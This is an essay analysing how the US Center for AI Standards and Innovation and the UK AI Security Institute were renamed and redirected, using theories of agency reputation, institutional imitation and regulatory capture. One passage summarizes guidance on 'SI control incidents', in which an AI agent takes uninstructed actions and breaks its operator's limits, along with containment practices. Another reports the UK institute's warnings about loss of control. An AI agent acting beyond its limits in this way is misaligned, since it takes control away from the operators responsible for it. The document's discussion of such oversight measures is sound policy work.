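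The center's youth made the change easier mainly because it had no statute and few tenured staff, but its small size may have mattered even more. A new leader can speak to a dozen people in one room, and the center had no regional offices where the old work could continue out of sight. A 30-year-old office of the same size inside the Commerce Department could be almost as easy to redirect.

The center's small size also makes its culture fragile. In an agency of 10,000, experienced staff can teach newcomers how to do the work even if many of their colleagues leave. ABC News reported that the center had lost staff by November 2026, and the plan to move three senior officials to the White House would remove some of the people best placed to teach the rest.

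## Reputation, renaming and control of publication

A dozen testers inside a measurement laboratory have little power of their own, however strong their culture. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that agencies can still gain independence if enough outsiders think well of them. An agency's name and publications matter a great deal in his theory because most outsiders know little else about it. Since 2025, political leaders have changed the US center's name twice and restricted what it publishes.

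### Autonomy from the beliefs of audiences

In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), Carpenter compared the US Post Office with the Departments of Agriculture and the Interior between 1862 and 1928. He called an agency autonomous when its officials act as they think best and politicians who would have preferred something else go along. This requires officials with aims of their own, the ability to carry them out, and a good reputation among groups that politicians can't easily ignore. The Post Office had all three by the early 20th century. It had begun delivering mail free to farms in the 1890s, and farmers came to depend on the service. Their support helped it win a savings bank in 1910 and a parcel service in 1912, over the objections of bankers and private express companies. The Interior Department never built a similar reputation and had much less freedom.

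Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010) applied the theory to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide, which was causing severe birth defects in Europe. When a newspaper reported her story in July 1962, she became a national hero, and Congress strengthened the FDA's powers within months. Drug companies began to plan their trials around what they thought the agency would accept.

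Principal–agent theory suggests instead that politicians leave an agency alone because it already does what they want. Carpenter thinks they may dislike its choices but find it too politically damaging to overrule an agency that voters and industries trust. The two explanations are hard to tell apart, because a historian who knows that an agency got its way can usually find praise for it in the archives. Carpenter partly answers this objection by including the Interior Department, which failed to win autonomy. His successful agencies took decades to earn their reputations, whereas Lutnick renamed the US center after 19 months.

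### Four kinds of reputation

Carpenter and George Krause's *Reputation and Public Administration* (2012) divides reputation into four kinds: performative, moral, procedural and technical. An agency can be strong in one and weak in another.

Performative reputation is the belief that an agency does its job well. A body that tests AI models would earn it by finding dangers that developers had missed, in time for someone to act. This is hard to show because a danger fixed before release leaves little trace. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* looked at the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their models GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable. In them, the companies credited the UK institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the US center with none. The center may have found some that the companies did not list, but outsiders can't know.

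Moral reputation is the belief that an agency is honest and protects the people it should. An AI tester's moral reputation depends mostly on whether people think it would report a danger that embarrassed a large company or the president. Lutnick's 2025 complaint about censorship was an attack on the institute's moral reputation, since he did not claim that its tests were wrong.

Procedural reputation is the belief that an agency follows fair and accepted rules, whatever it decides. To earn it, a tester would need to give every model the same tests and publish unwelcome results as well as welcome ones. The US center has published methods that others can check, but it is weak here because all the individual models it has publicly assessed since 2025 are Chinese.

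Technical reputation is the belief that an agency has the skills for difficult work, regardless of how well the work turns out. This is the strongest part of the center's reputation. Transformer described the center's staff as some of the best technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. In a letter about the center, Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, called NIST's experts a trusted resource for leading AI companies.

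Carpenter and Krause stress that an agency can seldom improve all four dimensions of its reputation at once. An AI tester that keeps companies' secrets will get access to more models, which helps its technical work, but the public will find it harder to judge whether the tester is fair.

### Answering critics

In *Organizational Reputation, Regulatory Talk, and Strategic Silence* (2013), Moshe Maor, Sharon Gilad and Pazit Ben-Nun Bloom tested whether an agency's reputation affects how it responds to criticism. They studied Israel's banking regulator from the late 1990s to the late 2000s, coding press opinions about it and whether it replied. The regulator tended to stay silent on subjects where its reputation was strong and replied more often about core parts of its job where its reputation was weaker or still developing. The likely reason is that an agency can ignore criticism where its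 reputation is strong, and a reply would only draw attention to it, while silence where its reputation is weak could look like an admission.

In a 2015 article, the same researchers found that the regulator's response also depended on the content of the criticism. It tended to deny charges that it was too strict. When accused of being too lenient, it was more likely to admit that a problem existed, though it mostly blamed someone else. Both articles cover one regulator in one country, and they can't show what it told its critics in private.

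The studies also assume that an agency decides for itself when to speak. When newspapers asked about the US center in 2026, the White House replied instead. The White House's silence on specific questions is therefore evidence about its own priorities, and the center's staff might have answered differently.

### Names imposed and names chosen

A hostile leader may rename an agency, but so may its supporters, in the hope that a new name will attract less hostility. In 1995 the House of Representatives voted to end funding for the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research, after the agency published advice that cast doubt on much back surgery and surgeons lobbied against it. The agency survived with a smaller budget and stopped writing such guidelines. In 1999 Congress passed a law renaming it the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. The change was meant to help the agency survive by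 removing the word "policy," which had made it a target.

The signature on a renaming therefore doesn't settle who wanted it. Other evidence is more useful.

| Evidence | If a leader imposed the name | If the agency or its allies chose it |
|---|---|---|
| First proposal | It came from the leader's office | It came from managers or supporters |
| Timing | It came with the leader's other changes | It followed a threat to the agency |
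| Reach | Many agencies changed together | One agency changed |
| Drafts | Managers learned the name late | Managers offered several names |

Even good records can mislead, because a manager who guesses what a minister wants and proposes it before anyone asks will leave a paper trail that looks like a free choice.

Political leaders more likely imposed the US center's 2025 name, though bargaining may also have played a part. NIST credited the change to Lutnick and Trump, and it came with a new mandate. But the change also followed the threatened dismissals of that February, and an early draft used the name "Center for AI Safety and Leadership", so at least one person in the department thought the word "safety" could stay. No public record shows who removed it.

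Each word in these names appeals to a different audience. "Safety" is largely a moral claim that appeals to people who worry about what AI will do to the public. It also covers so many possible harms that opponents could present it as a pretext for regulating speech. "Security", which the British government chose in 2025, is narrower and has support in both American parties. It also appeals to intelligence agencies, which often prefer to keep findings secret.

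The name "Standards and Innovation" relies on the reputation of the center's parent agency. In 1988 Congress renamed the National Bureau of Standards the National Institute of Standards and Technology and gave it more responsibility for helping American industry compete. Lutnick's name for the center also combines careful measurement with commercial growth. A company can work with a standards body without suggesting that its own product is dangerous.

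The intended audience for the term "super intelligence" is President Trump, who ordered the whole executive branch to use it. That order is enough to explain the name without looking at drafts.

### The terminology order

The Russian technology site iXBT, in *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), gives the number of Trump's September order as 14434. According to the trade news site ExecutiveGov, the order requires agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" in official communications, websites and documents that are not statutes. They do not have to change existing regulations, contracts or grants. A president can't amend a statute by order, so statutes keep the old term unless Congress changes them.

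Agencies decided for themselves how to apply these rules. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) describes an internal cable that extended the change to emails, speeches and official titles but left legal language and historical records unchanged. NIST was less consistent. It left the old name on the center's July report about a Chinese model, but The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, which summarizes a NIST announcement, calls the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan the "SI Action Plan".

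The new term could weaken the center's technical reputation somewhat, because a foreign engineer who finds a NIST document on testing "SI agents" may misread its subject. The damage is probably small, since readers in the field know why the wording changed.

### The Pentagon and NASA

Other agencies had to adopt the same term, and they help show how much an agency's name can change while its work stays the same. The Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. The office got a new logo and web address, and its head, Cameron Stanley, said its mission was to use "sovereign Super Intelligence" to secure military superiority. The department said existing programmes, requests for bids and partnerships with companies would continue. These include an $821 million order it had placed in July with Accenture Federal Services for work on a military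 data platform.

The office's one major change of control came before it was renamed. Since August 2025 its chief has reported to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering. On the evidence so far, the renaming changed only the office's name, but most of that evidence comes from the department itself and covers a short period.

NASA's leaders pushed the change hard. *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) draws on internal documents and recordings of meetings that show officials hurrying to change the agency's communications and digital systems while some employees raised concerns. The changes Dinner describes took staff time, but they were to wording and computer systems, and there is no sign that NASA altered its research or space missions because of the order. Trump imposed the term, but the speed was partly the choice of his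 appointees, who had reasons to show him that they were loyal.

The US center got its third name in the same way and kept nearly the same list of tasks. The more important change to its work was unrelated to its name and had begun four months earlier.

### The halt in model assessments

Amrith Ramkumar, citing unnamed people, reported in the Wall Street Journal on 9 June 2026 that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the center to stop publishing its assessments of models. The halt would last while the government carried out Trump's 2 June order on testing frontier models, but the center could continue testing and working with other agencies. Hindustan Times reprinted the article as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

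The national security reason for the halt comes from those unnamed people and from the order, which made the government's main test of cyber abilities classified. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, gave the Journal no reason for the halt, saying only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that Cairncross was doing excellent work.

Secrecy can keep criminals from learning which free models are good at finding software flaws, and it can keep developers from training their models to pass the tests. But the reports on particular models that the center had been publishing concerned Chinese systems that anyone could already download and try. Keeping such reports secret protects little, and American companies lose a warning about products they might be using.

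Some officials suspected a contest for control. Ramkumar's sources said that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over model evaluation, and that some colleagues resented the June order because they thought it gave the center's work to a new group. White House officials had also told the center to take down its May announcement of new testing agreements. Wanting more control is compatible with sincere concern about security.

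### Congress's questions

Budd, a member of the president's own party, raised the first objection from Congress on 26 June, well before the August questions reported by the Associated Press. He asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and that the center's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. Budd sent Lutnick only a copy, which suggests he thought the White House had made the decision. He was responding to a newspaper report, which makes this an example of what McCubbins and Schwartz called fire-alarm oversight.

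On 13 August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, asked Lutnick to justify the blocked reports by 1 September. He also complained that the center's latest evaluations no longer covered propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which the White House had asked it to study in 2025. In its September 2025 report on DeepSeek, the center had said that the company's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. Ten days before Khanna wrote, five Democratic senators had complained of a "black-box" process for restricting access to American models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They wanted an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary.

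In October, Democrats were still asking for the unpublished testing framework (Gold 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). In November, Cairncross's office declined to produce key documents about the framework, despite a September agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

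### What the center still published

The halt was never complete. The table lists the center's main publications after Ramkumar's article.

| Date in 2026 | Publication | Assesses a named model? |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Assessment of GLM-5.2, by the Chinese company Z.ai | Yes |
| July | Joint assessment with the UK institute of Kimi K3, by the Chinese company Moonshot AI | Yes |
| 16 October | Practices for handling incidents when training and testing AI agents | No |
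| 24 November | Draft on measuring uplift | No |

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a week after the halt became public, so the center started and finished its assessment while the restriction was supposedly in force. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) says that the model was probably the most capable one that anyone could download, and that its cyber abilities resembled those of an American model released four months earlier. The main findings cover abilities and safeguards but not censorship, which fits Khanna's complaint. The joint report on Kimi K3 found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. The British partner may have made that report harder to block, though no source says so.

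Officials may have granted exceptions for Chinese models, or the halt may have covered only some kinds of findings. But the timing doesn't fit a temporary halt well. The agencies finished the testing framework by 1 August, so reports should have resumed, yet NIST's list of AI news as of mid-November includes no later assessment of a named model. The list is incomplete, since it omits GLM-5.2, and Chris Fall's departure in July may also have slowed publication.

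The October document shows what the center could still publish. The center wrote its ten practices with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that in an "SI control incident", the document's central term, an agent takes significant actions nobody instructed and breaks the limits its operator set. Hijacking does not count, because a hijacked agent is following somebody's orders. The practices include giving agents as little access as possible, preparing ways to shut them down quickly, and checking the controls before restarting them. iXBT's article points out that none of these methods is fundamentally new.

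This guidance is consistent with a halt on assessments because it advises companies without disclosing how any company's model performed. It can raise the center's technical reputation with little risk of embarrassing anyone. Reports on named models do more for the center's performative and procedural reputation, because readers can compare them with later events and see whether the center treats companies alike. A principal who blocks those reports leaves the center's skills intact but makes it harder for the center to win the public support that, in Carpenter's theory, would protect it.

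The October practices also ask companies to voluntarily report incidents and near misses to the center and the National Security Agency, and to tell the public early where appropriate. If companies comply, the center will know more about AI failures than it did under Biden, while the public will depend largely on the companies' own accounts.

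## Imitation between institutions and the renaming of the UK institute

In Carpenter's theory, each agency earns its own reputation. Sociologists who study institutions find that organizations also borrow names and structures from one another, often without working any better. Borrowing might explain why a Labour government in Britain and a Republican one in the United States both dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI testing bodies within four months of each other.

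### Why organizations grow alike

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell called the growing similarity between organizations isomorphism and described three pressures that cause it. Coercive pressure comes from organizations that others depend on. A government that funds a charity can demand a certain kind of accounts, and the charity may adopt them before anyone asks. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, because managers who don't know what works tend to copy organizations that seem successful. In the late 19th century, Japan modelled its courts, army and police on those of France and its navy on Britain's. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members train in the same places, move between the same employers and bring the same idea of good practice with them.

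Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker (1983) found some support for the theory in the spread of civil service rules among American cities between 1880 and 1935. In the early years, city features such as size and share of immigrants helped predict whether a city adopted the rules. Later those features predicted very little, which suggests that cities were by then adopting the rules because people expected a modern city to have them. Cities adopted the reform quickly where their state required it.

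The theory is easy to overuse because any of the three pressures can produce the same resemblance. Dates and documents are better evidence of which pressure was at work. Mark Mizruchi and Lisa Fein (1999) reviewed the research that used the theory and found that American scholars favoured copying as the explanation even where coercion or professional norms could account for the result.

### Labels and daily work

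John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organizations adopt structures outsiders consider proper because this brings them legitimacy and money. These structures may get in the way of the work, so managers keep them separate from it, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. This is easier when nobody examines results closely. They noted that hospitals, for example, count the patients they treat rather than the patients they cure.

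James Westphal and Edward Zajac (2001) documented decoupling in business. Some large American companies announced plans to buy back their own shares, which investors like, and then bought few or none.

Under decoupling, a leader renames an agency to satisfy an outside audience but leaves its work alone because that work is already useful. The UK institute would fit this account if its new name suited an audience the government cared about while its researchers continued the same work.

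### From Bletchley Park to Munich

The institute began with a meeting in Downing Street in 2023 between Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), which reprints a New York Times article, Sunak recalled that "the pace of development was surprising even to them". He announced the institute that November at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park. His AI adviser, Henry de Zoete, led the work of setting it up.

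*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), gave the institute's mission as to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute would begin by evaluating abilities that criminals or hostile states could use, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and the risk that people could lose control of advanced systems. It would not certify any system as safe. The paper included both safety and security in the institute's scope and predicted that safer AI would lead more British organizations to use it.

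Labour won the general election of July 2024 on a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, a post by the blogger oliritchie, was still urging the party to keep that promise two years later. According to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, planned a bill that would also have made the institute an arm's-length body, the British term for a public body that operates at some distance from ministers. This would have given the institute a little of the insulation that the US center lacks.

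In January 2025 the government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme to use AI for economic growth. The next month it joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI Action Summit, citing concerns about global governance and national security. On 14 February, a few days after the summit closed, Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute had been renamed the AI Security Institute.

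### What Kyle dropped and added

In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said, "The work of the AI Security Institute won't change." The same press release announced a new criminal misuse team and ruled out a focus on bias. Ten days later, he told Parliament that the new name fitted "the priorities they have always focussed on" (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

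| Subject | Founding paper, November 2023 | Press release, 14 February 2025 | Statement to Parliament, 24 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Included | Included | Included |
| Bias and discrimination | Among the first subjects for evaluation | Outside the institute's focus | Left to other DSIT programmes |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Only cybercrime named | New team, working with the Home Office | As in the press release |
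| Loss of human control | Among the first subjects for evaluation | Absent | Included |
| Origin of models tested | Both open and restricted models | Absent | Any country, open or closed |

Kyle's word "always" doesn't match the founding paper, which listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the first things to evaluate. It better fits the joint tests of 2024, which concentrated on biology, cyberattacks, software development and safeguards.

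The Munich press release did not mention loss of control, and some readers concluded that the institute had dropped the issue. Meyer (2025) wrote in the Fortune article *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute "no longer appears to be focusing on potential for AI running amok". In his statement to Parliament, however, Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Kyle warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and called the institute critical to dealing with both. The security audience in Munich and the legislators in London heard rather different accounts of the institute, as decoupling would predict.

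Kyle (2025) also wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, that the new name brought the government "into line with public expectations of an organisation like the Institute". This is close to Meyer and Rowan's account of why organizations change their labels, though Kyle gave no evidence of what the public expected. He also said the institute's scientists were already working closely with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory, so at least one of the security partnerships in the Munich announcement was not new.

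The press release also announced an agreement with Anthropic. The government's new Sovereign AI unit, which is separate from the institute, would explore with the company how AI could improve public services and speed up scientific research. Meyer reported that the government would also plan its workforce policy using Anthropic's data on how people use its Claude model. The government disclosed no financial terms and said it wanted similar agreements with other companies.

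### Testing the explanations against the dates

Kyle announced the UK institute's new name 109 days before Lutnick announced the American one, so he can't have copied it. Lutnick didn't copy Kyle's name either, since he chose "Standards and Innovation" instead of "Security". France had announced a national institute for AI evaluation and "sécurité" two weeks before Kyle's announcement in Munich, but the French word means both safety and security, so the resemblance may only be a result of translation.

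Imitation explains the spread of the institutes much better than it explains the renaming. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar bodies in ten other countries, which often had British help. Governments that did not know how to test an AI model had a good reason to imitate one that was trying to. But when Australia announced its own body nine months after Munich, it chose the name Britain had just given up, AI Safety Institute. DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, an announcement from May 2026, uses both names.

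Coercive pressure from Washington is a more plausible explanation, provided that coercion includes acting in anticipation of pressure. Britain relies on American companies for the models it tests and on the United States for much of its intelligence. When Kyle spoke, Trump had been back in office for 25 days and had revoked Biden's order on AI. At the Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance had said that he came to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Meyer read the renaming as part of a strategy of "falling into lockstep" with Trump, and eWeek's article also described it as alignment with American policy.

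The strongest evidence for anticipation may be the promise that the institute would not focus on freedom of speech. The 2023 paper's priorities for evaluation had included disinformation and bias but not freedom of speech, so Kyle was ruling out work the institute had never claimed to do. Republicans in Washington often accused AI safety work of censorship, as Lutnick would in June, and Vance attacked European governments over free speech at the same Munich conference. Kyle may have had British critics in mind too, since Labour was defending its online safety law against charges of censorship.

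No public document shows that an American official asked for the change. Vance's Paris speech probably came too late to cause it, because he gave it only three days earlier, and a new name, a joint team with the Home Office and an agreement with Anthropic take longer than that to arrange. Trump's election in November 2024 would have left enough time. Kyle's instruction to test models from every country could be a sign of independence, but American officials would have found little in it to dislike, because he gave it a month after DeepSeek released R1 and praised American companies for taking security seriously.

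Since the Action Plan appeared a month before the renaming, the growth agenda fits the dates equally well, and the press release also mentioned growth repeatedly. But a government that wanted the institute to promote growth could have given it that task, as Lutnick later did with the US center. Kyle instead gave the commercial work to the Sovereign AI unit. The Conservatives had also already argued, in the institute's founding paper, that trusted AI leads to growth.

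Britain's defence and intelligence ties best explain why Kyle chose "security". By 2025 several British bodies had similar names, including the National Cyber Security Centre and the Laboratory for AI Security Research, and the word made the institute recognizable as one of them. The government was also planning to spend more on security. Eleven days after Munich, the prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced that defence spending would rise to 2.5% of national income by 2027.

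Professional norms work too slowly to explain the timing of the renaming, but they help explain why the testing changed so little. The institute recruits from universities, technology companies and intelligence agencies, and its staff share methods with testers abroad. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that Inspect, the institute's free software for running tests, is used by several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States. A tester who moved between these bodies would find much of the work familiar.

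Labour had replaced the Conservatives seven months before Munich, so the British case is not a clear example of redirection without new political principals. But the change of party is a weak explanation for the institute's new direction. Labour came to office promising more regulation of AI companies than the Conservatives had wanted, and Kyle, the minister who renamed the institute, had planned to put it on a firmer footing. His priorities changed after July 2024. The growth agenda and Trump's election both fall in that period, and the public record doesn't show how much either contributed.

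The planned law is a larger change than the new name. In July 2025 a legislator asked whether the government would give the institute statutory powers. The minister Feryal Clark answered that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, and she stressed the economic benefits of AI (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In November 2026 the institute still had no power to compel companies.

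### Leaders since the renaming

In autumn 2025 Adam Beaumont, the former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* said the appointment appeared to cement the focus on national security, and MLex's *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director* described it as a step "away from safety". The appointment came months after the renaming, so it may have resulted from the new emphasis but can't have caused it.

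Other appointments tied the institute to the growth agenda. Its founding director, Oliver Ilott, was promoted to a DSIT post that covered both the institute and AI opportunities. In August 2025 Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, also became the prime minister's adviser on AI. The UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* described her role as helping to unlock the benefits of AI and prepare for its effects.

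Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister on 20 July 2026 and dissolved DSIT. According to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*, the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy for the prime minister. This centralization gave the institute a new set of principals but did not change its name. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that in August Beaumont returned to GCHQ and de Zoete, who had helped Sunak create the institute, became its director. De Zoete's appointment is evidence of a move back toward the founding mission, if Beaumont's arrival was evidence of a move away from it.

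### Money and research

The institute's funding grew under its new name. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, says the government gave the institute £240 million in 2025 and puts its annual budget at about £66 million. By May 2026 The New York Times counted about 100 employees and £360 million in total government funding. In the Budget of October 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, added £120 million. Spread over four years, that would add £30 million a year, nearly half the annual budget Mint reports.

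Meyer and Rowan would expect an accepted label to attract money, and the institute's new funding did come in a package of spending on AI security. The Treasury argued in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) that the "economic opportunities from AI will only be realised" if the country can resist attacks that use AI. But other events could also explain the funding. According to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, the announcement came two days after governments and companies shut down websites because AI models had found serious flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The industry association techUK had also asked for more funding for the institute, as it recalled in *Budget Bytes* (2026). The government might have been just as willing to fund the institute that autumn under its old name, the AI Safety Institute.

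The institute's research since Munich covers both the "safety" and the "security" in the founding paper's phrase "safety and security". AISI, as the institute calls itself, found that recent leading open models trailed the best closed ones in cyberattack skills by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. This security work carries out Kyle's instruction to test open models. The institute has also published a large study in *Science* of how conversational AI persuades people, which is at least partly research on the social effects that critics feared it would stop studying.

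The institute has also continued to work on loss of control. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for outside research on making AI systems behave as people intend. Companies and foreign governments contributed to the fund. That October a minister listed "risks from autonomous systems" in the institute's remit.

On 30 November 2026 the institute published its directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes its warning that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", with no reliable evidence that they will be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham read part of the letter to a parliamentary committee, including the directors' belief, which they called highly uncertain,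 that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. A reader who knew only the institute's new name would not expect its most prominent public warning to be about losing control of AI.

The evidence mostly supports decoupling, with one narrow redirection. Kyle removed bias from the institute's remit and added crime, but the institute kept testing for the same dangers as in 2024 and spent more on loss of control. Published research is incomplete evidence, however, because the institute also works privately with the intelligence agencies. Meyer and Rowan thought that decoupling depended on outsiders not looking, which makes the institute an odd case for their theory because anyone can compare its name with its published reports.

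### Critics and defenders

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, told Meyer that the government no longer seemed to see bias and discrimination as a priority. He feared that a narrower institute would leave many harms unaddressed. The 2023 paper had named his organization among the groups whose work the evaluations of social effects would build on, so it had an interest in the question, and he was well placed to notice what had been dropped.

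Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, objected from the opposite side. She welcomed signs that the UK institute might examine the risks of using AI in defence, such as cyber vulnerabilities and leaks of sensitive training data. But she warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security could clear systems for military use before they were ready, and she wanted evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships. Under its founding paper, the institute does not declare any system safe, which partly addresses her concern, but a defence official could still treat a report that found few problems as permission to use the system.

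Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, defended the change by saying that its focus "from the start has been on security". Its published tests support this claim better than its founding paper does. In November 2026 Cavanaugh and Camilleri judged that the institute had been highly effective in its first three years and had found dozens of vulnerabilities before companies released their models. They think it should help develop a British industry of AI testing firms, which would require a political decision to widen its remit.

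The defenders' answer on bias is weaker. Kyle told Onwurah that DSIT was addressing bias through its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which gives grants to people developing remedies. Neither programme was set up to test the most advanced models before release, which was the institute's job under its founding paper.

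## Regulatory capture and dependence on AI developers

Khlaaf wanted evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships, but nobody can test an unreleased AI model without help from the company that built it. Critics of the two AI bodies worry that this dependence leads to capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it deals with instead of the public interest. Scholars developed the idea by studying regulators of railways, airlines and banks. It can also apply to a body with no regulatory powers, because companies care about what a government tester looks for and publishes.

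### Forms of capture

The best-known account of capture explains it by material interests. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because a government can do things that companies can't, such as keeping out competitors. A company with millions at stake will pay for lobbyists and campaign donations, while each of its customers loses too little to notice. Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let a new major airline into the American market since 1938.

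Marver Bernstein's *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) had earlier described capture as a result of aging. In his account, public anger creates a commission, which begins by fighting the industry. Then the public loses interest, and only the regulated companies still come to the hearings. The commission gradually accepts their idea of what is reasonable and ends up protecting them. This doesn't happen to every agency. The FTC was nearly 60 when its activist period began in the 1970s. Aging also can't explain the redirection of the US center, which was still new and had attracted more public attention over time.

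The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described capture through information in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). American courts can overturn a rule if the agency ignored an important comment, so officials have to deal with whatever companies send them. A company can send so much technical material that the agency struggles to assess it and consumer groups give up. In a later study of rules on toxic air pollutants, Wagner and two colleagues found that industry contacted the Environmental Protection Agency well over a hundred times as often as public interest groups did before the agency proposed the rules. An AI testing body is more vulnerable to developers leaving information out.

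James Kwak's *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2013) explains how regulators can sincerely come to agree with an industry. Officials tend to accept the views of people they see as like themselves, people they admire, and people they meet often and don't want to disappoint. Kwak thought this helped explain why American bank regulators trusted new financial products before the 2008 crash. Cultural capture is hard to prove, because an official who agrees with an industry may have been persuaded by the evidence.

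### The standard of proof

Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss thought scholars alleged capture too easily. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), they set a stricter test. A scholar has to state a view of the public interest that others could challenge with evidence, then show that policy moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted. The scholar also has to show that the industry intended this change and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

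Influence alone doesn't meet this standard because a company can persuade an agency to do something that is also good for the public. If a developer correctly tells a tester that the tester's method produces false alarms, the tester should change the method. A policy can also help an industry without any pressure from it. Carpenter showed in a 2004 model that the Food and Drug Administration might approve drugs from large, established companies faster just because it knows more about them.

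Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong from weak capture. A strongly captured agency does so much harm that the public would be better off without it, while a weakly captured one still does some good. Carpenter calls it "corrosive capture" when companies weaken rules instead of using them to block competitors.

People often accuse others of capture in AI policy for their own purposes. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant capture in Stigler's sense, in which a large company supports rules that would hurt smaller rivals. Critics of the Trump administration usually mean corrosive capture.

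### Research on AI companies' influence

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* in early 2024 with people who work on AI policy, including congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers. They excluded anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed each interviewee a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which ones mattered in AI.

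| Channel of influence | Interviews that mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or steering which problems officials discuss | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as private meetings | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Controlling what information officials receive | 9 |
| Status of executives and technical experts | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was already captured. They worried more about weak or missing rules than about rules that would shut out competitors. None of them thought officials identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak described. One interviewee mentioned the large number of industry comments on a NIST risk framework as a possible case of information overload.

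The interviews record what informed people believe, which is weaker evidence than a documented policy change. They also took place when the US institute was only a few months old. The interviewees gave 14 different goals for AI regulation, so even a small group of experts would struggle to agree on the view of the public interest that Carpenter and Moss require.

In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) analysed news articles about major international AI events for signs of corporate influence. They identified 27 established patterns of capture and compared the companies' techniques with those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. However, news articles tend to cover the influence that reporters can see, and finding that companies used a technique doesn't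 show that it changed a policy.

Opponents of regulation can also cite the risk of capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know more than officials, and a few companies hold most of the resources. It concludes that lawmakers who act hastily may give those companies more influence.

### What testers need from developers

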